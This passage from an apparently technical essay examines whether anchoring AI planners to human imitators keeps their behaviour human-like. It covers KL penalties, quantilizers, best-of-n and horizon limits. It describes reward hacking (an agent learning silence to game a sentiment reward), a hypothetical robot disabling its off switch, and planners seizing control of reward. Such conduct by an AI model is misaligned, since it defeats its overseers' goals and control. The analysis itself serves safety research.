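| Available actions | A list that people can read | Unlabelled, somewhere in the network |
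| How far ahead it looks | As far as the modeller decides | As far as helps to match the recordings |
| What human data can change | Usually the goal and β | Everything, including whether it plans at all |

Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky is much stronger for a hand-written planner, because anyone can read its goal and its possible actions. For a learned network, they have to argue that a subroutine which simulates people would receive a person's goal and actions. The model of taxi drivers that Ziebart and colleagues built scores routes by features of the road and chooses only which street comes next. It has no action that affects a computer, and no representation of the computer it runs on. Its goal may be a bad description of what drivers want, but it can't have a second, hidden goal.

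This advantage shrinks when the planner is a trained network. Exact planning takes too much computation in a large environment, so modellers often use reinforcement learning to train a network that approximates it. The PPO and AlphaZero models of Minecraft builders were networks of this kind. People can read the reward function used to train these networks, but not what the networks learned from it. Since the clearest evidence of hidden planning and of wrong goals comes from networks trained by reinforcement learning, risk 4 may be greater for such a model than for an imitator.

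However, a hand-written planner loses most of the protection that comes from training on human data. An imitator that plans too far ahead predicts people badly, and training can correct it. In a hand-written planner, training usually adjusts only the reward function and β, not the search.

For example, suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, and the planner rates one of them 5 points higher. On short tasks, people choose the higher-rated option 90% of the time. On long tasks, its benefits come later than most people look ahead, and they choose it only 20% of the time. If the recordings contain equal numbers of short and long tasks, people choose the higher-rated option 55% of the time overall. The best-fitting β is then about 0.04, and the model gives that option a probability of 55% on every task. An imitator could learn the 90% and 20% rates separately.

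Fitting the planner to the data has made it noisier but no more short-sighted. If someone later raises β, or has a machine take the planner's best option instead of sampling from its probabilities, the long-range plan returns in full. Adjusting the reward function instead would improve the fit by adding a spurious dislike of whatever the long-range option involves, and the planner would then search just as far ahead for ways to avoid it.

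A modeller can write human limits into the planner, as Collins and colleagues did with their player that looks one move ahead. But this adds only the limits the modeller knows about. An imitator can pick up others from the recordings, even if nobody has noticed them.

### When a machine carries out the plan

Cohen and Hutter's point that nothing carries out a simulated plan holds for a system that only makes forecasts, but not when a machine carries out the predicted actions. In their example, somebody might connect the predicted keystrokes to real email and bank accounts. The subroutine would have the same goal, actions and output as before, but that output would now send emails and move money.

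Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless system of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with rewards as well as on prediction, find its way through small mazes. The model wrote one move at a time, and a program carried it out. Before the model began to reason in text, probes could read plans of several steps from its activations. After it had reasoned, its activations related more to the next move.

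In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, so fetching the key was an instrumental goal. The model fetched the key and reached the end every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. This preference for keys changed where the agent went, whereas it would make no difference to anyone if it existed only as text.

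When a machine acts on the predictions of a learned imitator, safety depends on how human its plans are, as in the argument for the copycat. Cohen and Hutter rely on this when they discuss a story by Gwern Branwen in which an AI comes to believe that it is a superintelligent character and acts like one. They accept that someone could deliberately prompt an imitator to play that role, but they argue that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their writing wouldn't contain a plan that works, even with internet access. This is reassuring only while the system is no more capable than those authors, and reward training is meant to make models more capable than the people they first learned from.

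A hand-written planner has less of this protection. It has no hidden end to pursue, but it may use means the person would never find to pursue the end that the modeller ascribed to them. How far it can depart from what the person would do depends on its list of possible actions. If a model of an office clerk can choose only among the dozen things that clerks ordinarily do with an email account, a machine that follows it can do little that a clerk wouldn't. But if the list contains every message and payment that the account allows, the planner can search through combinations that no clerk has tried.

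## Can a planner be held close to what people do?

A short list of possible actions limits risk 3, in which a planner finds effective actions that no person would take, but it also removes options that a person occasionally needs. Another remedy penalizes unusual behaviour instead of shortening the list. The designer trains an imitator on recordings of people, uses its policy as the *anchor policy*, and subtracts points from the planner's score for departing from it.

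### A price on unusual actions

The planner then looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected value − λ × KL(π‖anchor)

The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from the anchor. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the whole expression is a sum over the actions:

sum of π(a) × [Q(a) − λ × ln(π(a) ÷ anchor(a))]

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise this sum, so the sum must grow at the same rate whichever action gains probability. Differentiating gives that rate as Q(a) − λ × ln(π(a) ÷ anchor(a)) − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

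π(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula this way. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, it cancels out and leaves the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. A Boltzmann-rational model is therefore a planner anchored to somebody who acts uniformly at random. A planner with a human anchor can also represent habits. For example, an imitator might have learned that the walker takes route A to the office on 90% of mornings, and routes B and C on 5% each.

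| Route | Value | Anchor | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| A | 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| C | 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

At λ = 10 the planner hardly departs from the walker's habit, and at λ = 0.2 it usually takes the best route. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the planner does too, for every λ.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

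In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether anchored planning predicts people better than imitation alone. For chess they used three existing imitators called Maia, each trained on about ten million online games between players with similar ratings (higher ratings mean stronger players). For Go they trained an imitator on professional games. They then added a tree search that explored 50 lines of play before each move, and varied how strongly the imitator's probabilities constrained it. The table shows the percentage of moves for which each model's first choice matched the person's.

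| Anchoring | Chess, rated about 1100 | About 1500 | About 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| 10 (strongest) | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 (weakest) | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search improved the predictions for every group, but too much made them worse than the imitator's. Weak players' predictions gained almost nothing from search and suffered most from too much of it. The best constraint on search was looser for strong players, which fits the evidence that experienced players look further ahead. The gains are small, at most 1.1 percentage points, but the standard errors are only about 0.1.

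Search improved playing strength much more than it improved predictions of people's moves. The imitator of players rated about 1900 plays clearly worse than those players, except in very fast games. With some search settings, it won more than 90% of games against the imitator alone and still predicted people's moves better. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the anchored planners against people, so we don't know how closely their strength matches a person's.

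Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy because the seven players move at the same time. Jacob and colleagues developed piKL for this game, and the same algorithm is behind the best models of Minecraft builders. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than searches without an anchor and was about 6% more accurate. Two players trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of orders.

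All the searches in this comparison, with or without an anchor, chose from at most 30 actions per player, the ones the imitator had rated most likely. The searches without an anchor still predicted people poorly, so limiting a planner to human-like options isn't enough to make it choose among them as a person would.

These are good results for predicting people, but they measure how often a model gets ordinary moves right. Risk 3 concerns actions so rare that a model could get all of them wrong without measurably lowering its accuracy.

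### One chance in a million

Suppose the anchor gives one action a probability of one in a million, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a single ordinary action. The planner is equally likely to take either action when the rare one's value is higher by λ × ln 1,000,000, or about 14λ. When it is higher by 20λ, the planner takes the rare action 99.8% of the time.

Making the action a thousand times rarer raises the required advantage only from about 14λ to 21λ. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while the advantage itself can be as large as the planner estimates it to be. Scores in Diplomacy lie between 0 and 1, so at λ = 0.1 the largest possible advantage is 10λ, which would give a one-in-a-million order a probability of about 2%. At λ = 0.001, an advantage of 0.014 would be enough to give the same order even odds. Outside games, values often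 have no natural upper limit.

A large advantage may also come from an error in the values, which is risk 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how selection by an imperfect score affects the real reward. In one possible pattern, the real reward rises at first, then falls once selection passes a threshold. A designer who could measure the real reward could stop at the threshold, but people use imperfect scores mostly because the real reward is hard to measure.

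The direction of the penalty matters too. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the kind of tree search used for chess and Go approximately maximizes value minus λ × KL(anchor‖π), with the two policies the other way round. The solution is

π(a) = λ × anchor(a) ÷ (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table shows how likely the one-in-a-million action becomes under each penalty.

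| Advantage of the rare action | Penalty on KL(π‖anchor) | Penalty on KL(anchor‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.000003 | 0.001 |
| 2λ | 0.000007 | 0.5 |
| 14λ | 0.55 | 0.93 |

With the tree search's penalty, the rare action needs a value advantage of only 2λ, instead of 14λ, to reach even odds, and an even rarer action would need no more. KL(anchor‖π) weights each action by how often people take it, so it penalises the planner for dropping common human actions but hardly at all for adding strange ones. Jacob and colleagues used this direction for chess and Go and the reverse for Diplomacy, and didn't find the choice critical. That is plausible for predicting ordinary moves, but it doesn't apply to preventing rare ones.

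In practice, a tree search can't favour a move until it has tried it, and a search of 50 lines will hardly ever try a one-in-a-million move. This protection disappears as the search grows. The anchor also weakens, because λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lines explored. Searching a hundred times as many lines cuts λ to about a tenth, unless the designer compensates.

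Grill and colleagues count AlphaGo among the programs that use this kind of search. Its anchor was learned from human games, but it still played a move that a human was very unlikely to choose, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol.

### When the anchor is itself a guess

The anchor is only a prediction of what the person would do, although the discussion so far has treated the two as the same. Suppose a clerk never sends money abroad, and the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator is still excellent by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) is about 0.001 nats. A planner that always sends money abroad has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the clerk. A limit of 7 nats from the imitator would therefore allow a planner that the same limit from the clerk would forbid.

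*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that pushing the imitator's error towards zero with more training doesn't solve this, at least for an idealized imitator. This imitator gives a weight to every model of the person that a computer could run. Each extra bit in a model's program halves its initial weight, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights as recordings come in.

For any good model of the clerk, there is a second model that behaves exactly like it until some simple event that has never happened, such as the office receiving an email in Icelandic, and afterwards plans as well as possible for some reward. The second program is only slightly longer, because instructions for a planner are short. If it needs 100 extra bits, its initial weight is 2^−100 times that of the first model. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then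 changes this ratio.

When the email arrives, the imitator assigns a small probability to optimal planning. A planner that switches to optimal planning at that point diverges from the imitator by at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, in total over the rest of its life. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action. To rule out the switch, a designer would have to limit the lifetime total to less than this, which leaves little room for useful departures from the imitator.

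Cohen and Hutter defended pure imitation partly by calling this kind of explanation of human behaviour cumbersome. That defence works for an imitator that samples its actions, because it would almost never follow an explanation with a weight of 2^−100. A planner searches for whatever earns the most reward at an acceptable penalty instead of sampling, and how cumbersome the explanation is determines the size of that penalty.

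More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complicated, which makes the second program longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. To illustrate this, they compare the simplest new event in the last month of somebody's life with the simplest new event in the second month. They also point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

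The theorem has demanding premises. No real computer can run the idealized imitator, and the planner has to be capable enough to find the policy that exploits it. Near-maximal reward also has to be dangerous, as it would be if the surest way to get it were to take control of the reward. A real network might rule out an odd possibility to which the idealized imitator still assigns some probability, and it would then be safer to hold a planner close to that network than to the idealized imitator.

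### A teacher who says nothing

To check whether the argument applies to real networks, Cohen and colleagues used the base language model Mixtral-8x7B as the anchor. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the same base model wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward.

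A fixed penalty for diverging from the base model was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never found one. So the researchers instead capped the agent's total divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the untrained base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89%.

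With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the anchor does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the anchor but not of the people whose writing the anchor had learned from. But they didn't measure how common such transcripts are, and internet text contains plenty of broken dialogue.

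When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although the average divergence per word fell. An agent can therefore have a low average divergence and still make one decisive switch in behaviour.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, capable planners are dangerous because a behaviour can be simple just by being optimal. Silence was simple and earned high reward in the experiment, but its simplicity didn't come from being optimal. The researchers also discarded one of four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. The only harm was that the teacher was rude.

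### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues would instead use the cautious imitator as the anchor. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. If the true model of the person is among the leading ones, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's. The planner then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. If the clerk never sends money abroad, some leading model gives this action a probability of zero, so the imitator does too, and no finite limit on divergence allows the planner to take it.

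Uncertainty about whether a person would take an action now counts against that action, whereas with an ordinary imitator it could allow the action. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the planner may have no acceptable action left, particularly in new situations, where the leading models' predictions differ most, and then it has to stop and ask. A theorem about the cautious imitator guarantees that the probability of asking falls towards zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. The planner could still ask many times. For example, a probability of t^(−0.4) after t actions satisfies the theorem, but it is still 2.5% after 10,000 actions, by which point the planner would have asked about 400 times.

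More basically, nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently for realistic tasks. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also accept that any way of keeping a machine close to human behaviour limits how far it can exceed people, and they hope for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

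### Quantilizers

The exponential formula can turn one chance in a million into near certainty because it has no fixed limit on how much it raises a probability. A *quantilizer*, an idea from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does have such a limit. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks actions by expected value, takes the top part of the human distribution, such as the best 10%, and picks from it at random.

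For the walker who takes A on 90% of mornings, the best 10% consists of the 5% on route B and another 5% on route A. The quantilizer therefore takes each route half the time. Route B has become ten times as likely, and nothing could become more likely than that. If a quantilizer uses the top share q, then

P(action, quantilizer) ≤ P(action, person) ÷ q

This is the copycat's inequality with c = 1/q. The expected harm from any hidden source is at most 10 times the person's for the top 10%, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. The values now matter only for the ranking. With the top 1%, an action that people take one time in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000, however good it looks. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on expected harm does better.

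A quantilizer also limits the damage from an imperfect anchor. If an imitator gives an absurd plan a probability of 2^−100, a quantilizer that chooses among whole plans can raise that to at most 2^−100 ÷ q. But this guarantee is relative to the imitator, so it is only as good as the imitator's estimates of rare events.

The idea has several weaknesses:

- The factor multiplies when the machine quantilizes each decision separately. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 allow a factor of ten billion. Ranking whole plans avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way of doing so for problems with a limited number of states and actions.
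- The guarantee covers hidden costs. *When to use quantilization* notes that the standard theorems assume that whatever the stated goal leaves out can only make things worse.
- Even a small rise can be too much. If ordinary people would cause a disaster on one day in 1,000, the top 1% of their behaviour could cause one on one day in ten.

A simpler related method, best-of-n, draws n actions from the anchor and takes the one with the highest score. It makes any action at most n times as likely as it was under the anchor. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that if the errors in the score are normally distributed, the average error of the chosen action grows without limit as n increases. The same effect led the shop to choose the price whose score was most inflated by error. If the machine adds suitable noise to the scores before choosing, the average error instead approaches s²/σ, where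 s is the typical size of the errors and σ is the level of the noise. The anchored formula gives the same result with λ in place of σ. Doubling λ therefore halves the average error, but also halves the pull towards actions that really are better.

### Capping β and shortening the horizon

A designer can also limit the planner without an anchor. If all values lie within a range R, a Boltzmann-rational planner chooses one option at most exp(β × R) times as often as another. With R = 10, this limit is about 22,000 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. But a low β moves the planner towards random behaviour, which is dangerous wherever most actions are harmful. The same calculation gives a better bound if the formula includes a human anchor, because no action can then become more than exp(R ÷ λ) times as likely as it was under the anchor.

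Limiting how far ahead the planner looks limits the advantage one action can have over another. If each step earns between 0 and r points and the planner looks h steps ahead, that advantage is at most h × r points. For example, the robot that would lose 2 points by disabling its off switch and then gain 0.1 a day leaves the switch alone if it looks fewer than 20 days ahead. But a short horizon doesn't prevent harmful actions that pay off quickly.

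A planner can also take account of consequences beyond its stated horizon. In Diplomacy, piKL looks only one turn ahead, but it scores the resulting positions with a network that has learned from human games how well such positions turn out, so the scores reflect long-term consequences. A short horizon excludes those consequences only if the score at the end of the search doesn't depend on anything that happens later.

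| Limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Penalty λ on KL(π‖anchor), values within a range R | No action more than exp(R ÷ λ) times as likely as under the anchor |
| Quantilizer with top share q | No action more than 1/q times as likely as under the anchor |
| Best of n samples | No action more than n times as likely as under the anchor |
| β with no anchor, values within a range R | No option more than exp(β × R) times as likely as another |
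| Horizon of h steps, 0 to r points per step | No advantage above h × r |

These limits can be combined. With a horizon of 10 steps, at most 1 point per step and λ = 5, the anchored planner can make an action at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. With a horizon of 100 steps, it could make the action up to about 500 million times as likely.

### What pure imitation gives up

If anchors don't reliably hold a planner close to what people do, a designer might prefer to drop the planner and use the imitator alone. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that this would give up an important human ability, which is to keep learning. Over a 20-year career, a person acquires new ways of thinking, and humanity invented language, mathematics and science without anyone to copy.

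Byrnes imagines an imitator that watches a program improve at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because a learning rule keeps changing its internal settings. After training, the imitator's settings are fixed, so to continue the improvement it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes within its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn is to run it. He believes a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between.

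Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back later, so it isn't limited to a single pass through its network. Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can already understand them. He predicted, though nobody has tested this, that a model trained on text without any linear algebra couldn't make progress in the subject even if it were given the textbooks. Another commenter suspected that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that imitate eight hours of expert work. Byrnes answered that a model trained on billions of lines of code can do such work without learning anything new.

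Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator, one that considers every possible program, could reproduce human learning. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to this kind of imitator doesn't reliably constrain a capable planner. For real networks, Byrnes's argument is strongest for long stretches of learning in fields that don't exist yet, and weaker for the many useful tasks that mostly recombine what people already know.

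If he is right, designers who want a machine that makes discoveries will add a learning process that isn't imitation, and the safety case for imitation won't cover what the machine learns that way. Anchored planning is one candidate, but a fixed anchor treats a useful new method and a dangerous one alike, since people have done neither. AlphaZero's training avoids a fixed anchor by using the results of each search to update the network that guides the next one. A designer could update a human anchor in the same way. If the values stay the same, k rounds of the anchored formula multiply the original anchor by exp(kQ ÷ λ), which is equivalent to dividing λ by k. After ten rounds, the one-in-a-million action needs an advantage of only 1.4λ to reach even odds, although no single round departed far from the one before.
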